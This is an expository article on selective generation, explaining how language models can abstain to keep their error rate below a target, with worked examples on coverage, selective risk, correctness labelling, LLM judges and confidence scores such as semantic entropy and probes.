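# Selective generation: limiting a language model's errors by letting it abstain, and why a consistent surrogate loss does not guarantee the target error rate

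## What it means for a model to abstain

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Given a question, it will normally produce an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Selective generation is a way to limit these errors by adding a rule that checks each answer and either returns it or replaces it with "I don't know". The language model and the rule together form a selective generator. The user gets fewer answers, but ideally a larger share of them are right.

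Chow studied abstention in papers from 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition, where a machine assigns an input (a scanned character, say) to one of a fixed set of classes and may reject inputs that are too ambiguous. Engineers called this a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, extended the method to free text. Most of the mathematics still comes from classification, where it is easier to learn because a predicted class either matches the true label or does not.

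### Coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x)$, and the selector $g$ maps $x$ to 1 or 0. The system returns $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and abstains when $g(x) = 0$. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) take $f$ as already trained and choose only $g$. They suspect that the best pair requires training both together, but the problem is simpler with $f$ fixed, and this is the usual situation for someone using a language model they can't retrain.

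In practice, the selector is nearly always a threshold on a confidence score, a number used to rank answers. The system returns only the answers whose score reaches the threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the standard recipe as learning a confidence function and then setting the threshold.

Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system returned it:

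$$\text{coverage} = P(g(X)=1)$$

$$\text{selective risk} = P(f(X)\text{ wrong} \mid g(X)=1) = \frac{P(f(X)\text{ wrong and } g(X)=1)}{P(g(X)=1)}$$

If a selector withholds every answer, its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero. Such a selector makes no mistakes but is useless, so neither selective risk nor coverage means much without the other.

Here are ten invented answers, sorted by confidence score.

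| Score | Answer | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | returned | returned |
| 0.94 | wrong | returned | returned |
| 0.90 | right | returned | returned |
| 0.86 | right | returned | returned |
| 0.81 | right | returned | withheld |
| 0.74 | right | returned | withheld |
| 0.66 | wrong | withheld | withheld |
| 0.58 | right | withheld | withheld |
| 0.45 | wrong | withheld | withheld |
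| 0.31 | wrong | withheld | withheld |

With no threshold, the system returns all ten answers and four are wrong, so the error rate is 40%. At a threshold of 0.70, it returns six answers and one is wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. At 0.85, it returns four answers, including the same wrong one, so coverage falls to 40% and selective risk rises to 25%.

This happens because selective risk is the number of wrong answers returned divided by the number of all answers returned. A stricter threshold cannot increase the number of wrong answers, but it also reduces the total. Selective risk falls if the newly withheld answers were wrong more often than the average answer returned before, and rises if they were wrong less often. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 withheld two right answers and no wrong ones. If the score ranked questions perfectly by their true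 chance of error, a stricter threshold would never raise selective risk over the whole population of questions. Real scores rank questions imperfectly, and small samples add noise, so raising the threshold is not a reliable way to meet an error limit.

### A price on abstention

Something has to determine where the threshold goes. Chow's approach was to put a price on abstaining. A wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$, a right answer costs nothing, and the goal is the lowest average cost. This cost is the rejection loss, and its average is

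$$P(f(X)\text{ wrong and } g(X)=1) + c \cdot P(g(X)=0).$$

On the ten answers with $c = 0.3$, the threshold 0.70 gives one error and four abstentions, for a total loss of $1 + 4(0.3) = 2.2$. The total is 2.8 at the threshold 0.85 and 4 if the model answers everything, and no threshold gives a lower loss than 0.70. At $c = 0.6$, each abstention adds enough to the loss that the best threshold falls to 0.58.

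Suppose the probability $r(x)$ that $f(x)$ is wrong were known for every question $x$. Returning the answer has an expected loss of $r(x)$ and abstaining has a loss of $c$, so the best selector returns the answer when $r(x) < c$, or equivalently when the probability of being right exceeds $1 - c$. This is Chow's rule, and either choice is equally good when $r(x) = c$. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) derives the rule in the same way, by comparing the two losses at each input. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's later paper, adds a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection under the optimal rule.

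The weakness of Chow's rule is that it requires knowing the chance of error. Chow assumed that the underlying probability distributions were known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. On remote-sensing images, a separate threshold for each class did better.

The penalty for abstaining can also be hard to set. Sometimes it has a natural meaning. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering further medical tests and passing a caller to a human representative, whose costs someone could in principle look up. The penalty is harder to set in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands the car back to the driver. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point to cases where errors and abstentions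 are not measured in the same units.

### A limit on errors

The alternative is to name the error rate one can live with and answer as many questions as it allows. With $\alpha$ for the target risk, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximise coverage} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{selective risk} \le \alpha.$$

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe the goal as a learning system that takes an error limit, such as 2%, and produces a classifier that stays within it with the largest possible coverage. On the ten answers above, a limit of 20% gives a threshold of 0.70. Raising the threshold can sometimes raise the error rate. With a limit of 25%, a threshold of 0.58 meets the limit, with two errors in eight answers, but the stricter threshold of 0.66 exceeds it, with two errors in seven.

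It would be natural to guess that the best selector under a 5% limit returns an answer whenever its own chance of error is at most 5%. That guess is wrong, and the reason matters for everything later. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and the model errs on 2% of them. Another 30% are middling, with a 10% error rate, and the remaining 20% are hard, with a 30% error rate. Answering only the easy questions gives a selective risk of 2% at 50% coverage, which leaves a good deal of the allowance unspent. Answering the middling ones as well gives

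$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10}{0.5 + 0.3} = 0.05,$$

exactly the limit, at 80% coverage. The system now answers questions on which it is wrong twice as often as the limit, and the easy questions pay for them.

Franc and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every question with $r(x)$ below $\alpha$ adds slack, and the best selector uses that slack to answer questions above $\alpha$, starting with the least risky, until none is left. As in Chow's rule, the result is a threshold on $r(x)$, but here it is at or above $\alpha$. Sometimes the slack runs out partway through a group of equally risky questions. If the limit in the example were 4%, the easy questions would leave enough slack for only five ninths of the middling ones, so the optimal selector would answer each middling question with probability 5/9. The theorem holds for any fixed predictor, good or bad, as long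 as $r(x)$ is that predictor's own chance of error.

The reverse problem fixes the coverage and minimises the selective risk, and Franc and colleagues show that its solution has the same form. The formulations therefore share one family of optimal selectors but differ in how they pick a member of it. In the example, a penalty of $c = 0.2$ for abstaining selects the easy and middling questions, which gives a selective risk of 5%. If the mix changes to 20% easy, 60% middling and 20% hard, Chow's rule with the same penalty selects the same two groups and is still optimal, but the selective risk rises to 8%. With exact probabilities, the selective risk stays below $c$, because every answer returned has a chance of error below $c$. How far below depends on the questions, so someone who needs a selective risk of 5% cannot work out the right penalty from that target alone.

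A limit can also apply to quantities other than the selective risk. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, cap the error separately for each of two classes and have the classifier abstain as rarely as the caps allow. Their example is medical diagnosis, where missing a high-risk patient does far more harm than ordering unnecessary tests for a healthy one.

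El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest error limit, a guarantee of zero errors, in a setting without noise, where one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right. Their strategy is to keep every candidate that fits the training data and to abstain unless all of them agree. With finitely many candidates, the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, the strategy may reject every input. For linear classifiers, they construct a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must do so. Very small error limits can therefore greatly reduce coverage, even without noise.

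### From class labels to generated text

A language model does not choose from a list of classes. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens produced so far. A decoding rule then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the steps:

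$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer's probability is their product, 0.684. A twenty-token answer has a probability of only about 0.36, even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.95.

This number is the probability of a particular string of words, so it can't be put straight into Chow's rule, which uses the probability that the answer is right. If a correct answer has five natural phrasings, the model may give each of them a low probability. The product can still be used as a confidence score, because applying a threshold requires only a ranking. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this type, the probability the model gives to the option it selected, on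 multiple-choice questions, where the phrasing problem doesn't arise.

The definitions of coverage and selective risk apply to text unchanged, except that "wrong" must be defined by a correctness relation, a stated test of whether a generated answer is right for a question. Lee and colleagues call their error rate a false discovery rate. Like selective risk, it is a conditional probability: the chance that the answer fails the test, given that the output was not "IDK". They call coverage "selection efficiency".

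### Training, calibration and test data

Coverage and selective risk are probabilities over all the questions the system might receive, so nobody can observe them directly. Researchers have only a finite number of questions with known answers, which they use in three ways. They train the predictor, and sometimes the confidence score, on the training data. They use a calibration set, kept out of training, to choose or certify the selector. They use the test data only to measure how well the finished system performs.

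Keeping them apart matters because anyone who tries enough thresholds on the same few answers will find one that looks excellent by luck. On the ten answers above, for example, a threshold of 0.95 returns one answer, which is right, so the observed selective risk is zero.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly. They split those images into halves of about 5,000, set the threshold on one half and measured on the other. For a target risk of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. The guarantee they wanted has the form

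$$P(\text{selective risk} > \alpha) < \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a bad threshold, and $\delta$ limits how often that happens; they set it to 0.001. The quantity $1 - \delta$ is the confidence level. How to choose a threshold that earns such a guarantee is a statistical problem of its own, treated further on.

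All of this assumes that the calibration questions and the later questions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Independence fails if, for example, the calibration set contains many rewordings of a few questions, because a thousand such entries carry much less information than a thousand separate questions. The distribution changes when users start asking about other things. When Salem and colleagues mildly changed the mix of question groups between calibration and use, the error rate within a group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials with a standard threshold.

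When a selector is learned from data, we can ask whether its average rejection loss approaches the lowest possible value and whether the particular selector deployed keeps its selective risk below $\alpha$. The example with the changed mix gives a reason to treat these questions separately, since Chow's rule was optimal there for its abstention penalty but returned wrong answers 8% of the time to a user who wanted 5%.

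## When a generated answer counts as wrong

Measuring selective risk requires deciding which returned answers are wrong. For class labels, a program can do this by checking whether the output is identical to the true label, a test usually called exact match.

Exact match fails for text because a question can have many right answers, while a data set usually contains only one. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It's Paris", exact match counts an error. Lee and colleagues call the gap between true and measured correctness metric misalignment. It also affects less strict comparisons such as the F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share. "The film was released in 2008" and "The film was released in 2009" share five of their six words, but at most one is right.

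Exact match almost never passes a wrong answer, but it fails many right ones. A calibration set labelled this way contains far more errors than the model made, so the selector may have to withhold nearly every answer to stay within its error limit. Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 random splits of their data, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and an error limit of 25%. They found a selector they could certify on every split with human labels, but on none with exact match.

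### Acceptable outputs, judged by people

One approach is to define a set of acceptable outputs for each input and count an output as wrong if it falls outside the set. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) does this for decontextualization, the task of editing a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense on its own and keeps its meaning. Nobody could list every acceptable output, since putting a good rewrite into the passive voice gives another good rewrite, but a person can read the model's output and judge whether it is acceptable.

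Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 outputs of a single model themselves, and some outputs took several minutes to label. They marked 1,019 as right and 220 as wrong. The other 761 used information that appeared only in the page's title. For example, on a page called "Goldie Taylor", the passage said "Taylor" and the model added "Goldie". The addition is probably correct, but the passage alone doesn't establish it, since "Taylor" could refer to a relative.

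They counted the title cases as right because such additions are likely to be true on Wikipedia, though they noted that this assumption would be less safe for a novel. This gave the model an error rate of 11% on 2,000 outputs. Counting the title cases as wrong would have raised it to 49%.

This choice also limits the coverage that any selector can reach, however good its confidence score. A perfect selector returns every right answer and then adds wrong ones until it reaches the error limit. With a 5% limit, its coverage is the share of right answers divided by 0.95, which is about 94% if the title cases count as right and about 54% if they count as wrong.

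### Entailment and its direction

Lee and colleagues use entailment, a relation from linguistics, to decide whether a generated answer is right. One sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis is true given the premise. If the premise makes the hypothesis false, the relation is contradiction, and if it does neither, the relation is neutral. The generated answer is the premise and the reference answer is the hypothesis, so an answer counts as right if the reference follows from it. The reference has to be a full sentence, since "1821" on its own doesn't assert anything.

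Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it entails the reference, so it must contain at least as much information as the reference. This is reasonable for question answering. If the reference is "Napoleon died in 1821", the answer "Napoleon died in May 1821" passes, but "Napoleon died in the nineteenth century" fails even though it is true. If the reference had to entail the answer instead, the vague answer would pass and the precise one would fail.

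However, an answer can entail the reference and still add something false. "Napoleon died in Paris in 1821" entails the reference, but he died on Saint Helena. Longer answers leave more room for such additions, which is one reason some methods check each claim separately.

Human labels don't always follow the strict definition either. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, was asked who plays Draco Malfoy and answered "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton." The reference was "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies." The answer fails exact match but passes entailment, provided the reader already knows that Tom Felton is Thomas Andrew Felton and that Draco Malfoy is a character in those films, which most people would grant.

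The other question was when the movie Benjamin Button came out. The model answered that it "was released in 2008", and the reference gave the date as December 25, 2008. The label is again "correct", but the answer doesn't entail the reference as the definition requires, because a film released in 2008 need not have come out on that day. Entailment holds only from the reference to the answer. The model also got the title wrong, calling the film *The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button* instead of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. The label is still sensible as a judgement of whether the answer would satisfy the person asking. A guarantee built on such labels limits the rate of answers that the annotators would call wrong.

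Lee and colleagues also use a score from an entailment classifier, a model trained to assign probabilities to entailment, neutral and contradiction. The score is

$$1 - P(\text{contradiction}),$$

which is weaker than entailment because it gives full credit to neutral pairs. Suppose the classifier assigns 5% to entailment, 90% to neutral and 5% to contradiction. The score is 0.95, even though the classifier sees almost no sign that the reference follows from the answer. They use human labels to choose the cutoff on this score, which limits the damage.

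Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use a stricter criterion in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They break scientific claims into conditions and check each one against sentences of evidence. A condition passes only if it has a high probability of being entailed by the evidence, and a neutral result counts as missing support. A condition with an unsupported detail should therefore fail.

### Running the code

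People find it hard to tell whether two programs do the same thing, but a computer can run both. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, use this to label generated code without human annotators. Their correctness relation relies on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce.

They get the tests by fuzzing, a technique that security researchers use to find bugs by running a program on many randomly altered inputs. Jeong and colleagues instead run the reference solution on such inputs and record what it outputs. A generated program counts as right if its probability of passing a random test is at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of failures they tolerate. (They write α for this tolerance, but it is unrelated to the target risk.)

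Nobody can run every possible test, so the method computes a lower confidence bound on the pass probability from a limited number of tests. It adds tests until the bound reaches $1-\gamma$ or 150 tests have been run, and labels the program right if the bound reaches $1-\gamma$. In the main experiments $\gamma$ is 0.35, so a "right" program may fail up to 35% of the tests. With the usual 95% bound, seven passes in a row are enough to earn that label, while a $\gamma$ of 0.05 would require 59.

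Most programmers would find this definition generous. In one of Jeong and colleagues' examples, with a tolerance of 30%, a program that finds the winner of a table tennis queue counts as right even though it simplifies the rules and misses corner cases. They allow for failures because no current generator always returns correct code, and they recommend a small tolerance for the best models.

Their experiments also show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the tests. With the original tests, GPT-4o solved 51.5% of the problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 52.6%. With the additional tests, these shares fell to 48.3% and 48.0%, which reversed their order. Tolerating 30% failures raised them to 57.7% and 56.6%.

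For selective generation, Jeong and colleagues set an error limit of 30% at a confidence level of 90%. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong without abstention. With abstention, the selector returned programs for 33.7% of the problems, and 22.4% of those programs were wrong. When the researchers instead counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, the selector returned almost no programs, which is an extreme case of metric misalignment.

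Coverage depended much more on the error limit than on the number of tests. With only 21 tests per problem, coverage on APPS was 33.9%, slightly more than with the full method. For DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, coverage was 99.5% at an error limit of 30%, 51.5% at 20% and 7.6% at 15%.

This method needs a reference program, and any bug in that program becomes part of the tests. The pass probability applies to inputs the fuzzer produces, which may differ from those users supply.

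### A language model as judge

Most text can't be checked by running it, and reading it takes time, so a second language model, the judge, often grades the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge's reliability with two numbers: sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails. Estimating them requires answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

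Judges agree closely with humans on short factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests assistants on the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer also agreed with all 50 sampled judge decisions. That sample is small, though. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 random checks without a disagreement.

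Automated judges agree with people less often when an answer can be partly right. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers questions about statutes, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge was too strict. Of all the answers, 10.8% were accepted by people but failed by the judge, often for being accurate but not specific enough, and only 0.9% were passed by the judge but rejected by people.

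*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), on an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, found the opposite problem, a judge that was too lenient. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.442 for correctness, while people gave them 1.240. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.144. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades for written judgments from a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades. So a judge may be too strict on one task and too lenient on another, and a good result on short questions doesn't transfer to legal writing.

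A judge's performance also depends on what it is given to read. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving three judges the source text raised their scores from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases.

Some apparent judge errors are disagreements about what counts as wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, while the judge could flag any conflict with the source. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22. Two others came from mistaken labels, and one was unclear. The judge and the human annotators must apply the same criterion for correctness before the judge's error rate can be measured.

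### Why new models need new labels

When another model answers the same question differently, the reference answer still applies, but the new answer needs its own verdict, such as "right". Mohri and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of their approach, since their 2,000 labels apply only to the model that produced the outputs. Lee and colleagues took their questions from one collection, Natural Questions, but had to label 7,374 answers from Alpaca-7B and another 4,595 from GPT-3.5-Turbo. New labels are also needed when a company updates its model or changes the prompt, because the answers change.

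Unit tests and judges reduce this work because they can run again on the new answers. People still have to recheck a judge's error rate, because a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, and a judge that caught the obvious ones could miss the subtle ones.

### How labelling error enters the guarantee

The effect of wrong labels follows from simple bookkeeping. Lee and colleagues split the true error rate into three parts. Among the answers returned,

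$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{labelled wrong}) + P(\text{wrong but labelled right}) - P(\text{right but labelled wrong}).$$

In *Beyond Case Law*, for example, the judge failed 37.9% of all answers. Adding the 0.9% that it wrongly passed and subtracting the 10.8% that it wrongly failed gives 28.0%, the error rate by human judgment.

Suppose a system has a certified selective risk of 5%, based on a judge's labels. At that rate, the judge would fail 50 of 1,000 returned answers. If it also passes 30 wrong answers, there could be up to 80 errors, a true rate of 8%. If 20 of the 50 failed answers are actually right, the true rate is 6%. Someone who doesn't know how many right answers the judge fails has to assume 8%. To keep the true rate at 5% even in that case, the system would need a certified rate of 2% against the judge's labels.

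The 3% here is a share of all returned answers. A judge that misses 3% of the *wrong* answers distorts the error rate much less, since a measured rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of about 5.2% at most. A reported agreement of 97% doesn't show which case applies.

The judge's error rate also has to be measured on the answers the system returns. If a judge wrongly passes 0.9% of all answers and the system returns only 20% of them, all of those wrong passes could be among the returned answers, where they would make up 4.5%. This could happen if the judge and the generator tend to make the same mistakes. Because the measurement is itself uncertain, showing with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong passes is below 3% takes about 100 human-checked answers, even if none of them is a wrong pass.

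Jeong and colleagues allow for labelling error in their bound by reserving 5 percentage points for programs that the tests wrongly pass. A limit of 30% therefore leaves 25% for errors that the tests detect. Without this allowance, coverage on APPS rose from 33.7% to 46.3%, but the error rate exceeded the limit in one of their comparisons.

The proof of the 5% figure assumes the number of tests is fixed in advance, but the procedure stops as soon as the bound is high enough. If the same tests both decide when to stop and supply the label, a bad program gets several chances to pass. With a tolerance of 35%, a program that passes 64.9% of tests should count as wrong, but it would be labeled "right" within twelve tests about 7% of the time. Using the first tests only to set the number, then drawing new tests for the label, would avoid this.

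## The confidence score that ranks answers

A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence score ranks them. If every right answer scored above every wrong one, some threshold would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Researchers often measure the quality of the ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0.5. The ten answers used earlier form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

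### Ranking and calibration

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it may not behave like one. A score $S$ is calibrated if 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(\text{right} \mid S = t) = t.$$

If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a score of 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) also gives this example in general form. This score is useless for selection, because any threshold returns either every answer or none. Another score might give 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one. That score is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.15 returns all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

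Better calibration therefore need not improve selection. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that rescaling the scores without changing their order keeps the same answers at any given coverage. Mbacke and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that its own answers to questions from Natural Questions were right. Rescaling with a single fitted number cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.322 to 0.016, but it couldn't change the AUROC, which was 0.715.

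Some calibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so answers that had different scores become tied.

### The probability of the answer

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are right. A common correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

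$$s(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}.$$

The three-token answer in the first section was more probable than the twenty-token one, but the geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, so correcting for length ranks the twenty-token answer higher.

Averaging can hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the date in a twenty-token sentence and 0.99 to every other token. The geometric mean is 0.93, even though a wrong date would probably make the whole sentence wrong.

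### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with random choice of tokens, and check whether the samples support the answer. Lee and colleagues use an entailment classifier for this. With $K$ samples $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_K$, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1 - P(\tilde y_k \text{ contradicts } y)\bigr).$$

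Different phrasings no longer reduce the answer's score, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't contradict each other. When answers come from a short list, the score can be the share of samples that give the most common answer.

The share of samples that give the majority answer can be too coarse to rank answers. *SCOPE* (2026) tested it on two Qwen2.5 models that judged which of two responses was better. With five samples and two options, the share can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 1. Majority voting raised the judges' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the share's AUROC was at or below chance in five of six cases.

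Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The method puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other, adds up the probability of each group $m$, and computes the entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_m p(m \mid x)\,\log p(m \mid x).$$

Someone without access to token probabilities can use the share of samples in each group to estimate that group's probability. If ten samples all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings, the entropy is about 0.90 with natural logarithms. Low entropy means high confidence, so the system returns an answer when $H(x)$ is below a threshold.

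Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary, so another sample would probably give a different one. It does not detect a popular misconception that the model has learned, because the model will repeat the same answer every time and the entropy will be zero.

### A classifier trained on labelled answers

With labelled answers, one can also train a classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Logistic regression is a common choice:

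$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x,y) + b)}},$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describe the question and answer, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The numbers may come from inside the language model, in which case researchers call the classifier a probe. (Training a selector directly, with a loss that includes the price of abstaining, is a different method with its own section below.)

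Mbacke and colleagues trained two classifiers for use with models whose internals they couldn't see. The classifiers' features were existing confidence scores and the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set. They tested three GPT-4.1 models on four sets of questions and compared the better classifier with the best of three sampling scores, each based on 21 responses per question. The classifier had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

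The classifier's gains over the best existing score were often small, but which score was best changed from task to task. On SciQ, a multiple-choice science exam, GPT-4.1's self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.895, the best sampling score had 0.653, and the classifier had 0.911. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, sampling did better than self-report, with 0.769 against 0.632, and the classifier reached 0.782. Much of its performance on SimpleQA came from the extra samples, since a version that used only one response per question dropped to 0.667.

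### What perfect calibration would guarantee

Raising a threshold can raise the selective risk, as it did with the ten answers. Lee and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that this can't happen over the whole population if the score is perfectly calibrated with respect to the correctness relation.

The proof is short. Under calibration, the share of right answers in any group defined by its scores equals the group's average score. Take two thresholds $\tau < \tau'$, and let $w$ be the share of answers above $\tau$ that also reach $\tau'$. Then

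$$1 - \text{risk}(\tau) = E[S \mid S \ge \tau] = w\,E[S \mid S \ge \tau'] + (1-w)\,E[S \mid \tau \le S < \tau'].$$

The first average on the right is at least $\tau'$ and the second is below $\tau'$. Dropping the second group therefore can't lower the overall average, so $1 - \text{risk}(\tau') \ge 1 - \text{risk}(\tau)$, and the selective risk can't rise.

The same argument shows how to set the threshold. The answers returned at $\tau$ have an average score of at least $\tau$, so if the score is calibrated, a threshold of $1-\alpha$ keeps the selective risk at or below $\alpha$. The lemma holds even without calibration, as long as answers with higher scores are right at least as often as answers with lower ones. But it doesn't guarantee that a stricter threshold lowers the risk. Under the constant score of 0.7, for example, the risk never changes.

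Real scores can break even the weaker condition. Here are 1,000 invented answers, in which the most confident group includes a block of errors.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Selective risk with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 50 | 18.6% |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 28% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowers the risk, but raising it further to 0.95 more than doubles the risk. No threshold meets a limit of 15%. The middle group alone would meet it, with 10% of its answers wrong, but any threshold that returns the middle group also returns the top one.

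### When the model is confidently wrong

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports such blocks of tied answers in practice. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a substantial share of Qwen3-4B's answers had a semantic entropy near zero, and these included both right and wrong ones. An entropy threshold can't separate these tied answers. A probe trained on labelled answers gave them different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

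The probe didn't always rank answers better than semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for Qwen was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy, but for Llama-3.2-3B the probe scored 0.813 and semantic entropy 0.884. The two scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them usually gave better results than entropy alone.

With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought the error rate down to 15% at a useful coverage. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate that a threshold could reach. A score can have a high AUROC and still have this problem, because AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, while meeting a strict error limit depends almost entirely on the few highest-ranked answers. All the models tested had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may fail differently.

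Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* by sampling from more than one model. They first looked at easy programming problems on which at least three of six sampled programs were wrong. When all six came from the same model, at least five behaved identically on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

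Their score, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the models' probabilities for each group of equivalent programs and takes the entropy of the result:

$$H_{\text{ens}}(x) = -\sum_m \bar p(m \mid x)\log \bar p(m \mid x), \qquad \bar p(m \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(m \mid x).$$

The ensemble's entropy equals the average entropy of the $L$ models plus a term for how much they disagree. If two models each always give one wrong answer, both have zero entropy. The ensemble's entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if those answers differ and zero if they match.

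In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues drew 12 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, either all from one model or six from each of two. They grouped the programs by their outputs on generated tests and returned one program from the largest group. The table shows the share of correct programs accepted when the threshold accepts 5% of the incorrect ones.

| Main model | One model | Two models |
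|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

The 5% here is the share of incorrect programs that were returned, whereas selective risk is the share of returned programs that are incorrect. One can be converted to the other using the accuracies that Wei and colleagues report. They label these accuracies as coming from a 10% setting, but the numbers fit only the 5% setting, and for Qwen3-8B they imply that about 56% of the programs passed. On that basis, using a second model raised coverage from about 24% to 43% and cut selective risk from about 9% to 5%. These are measured trade-offs and are not guaranteed for new problems.

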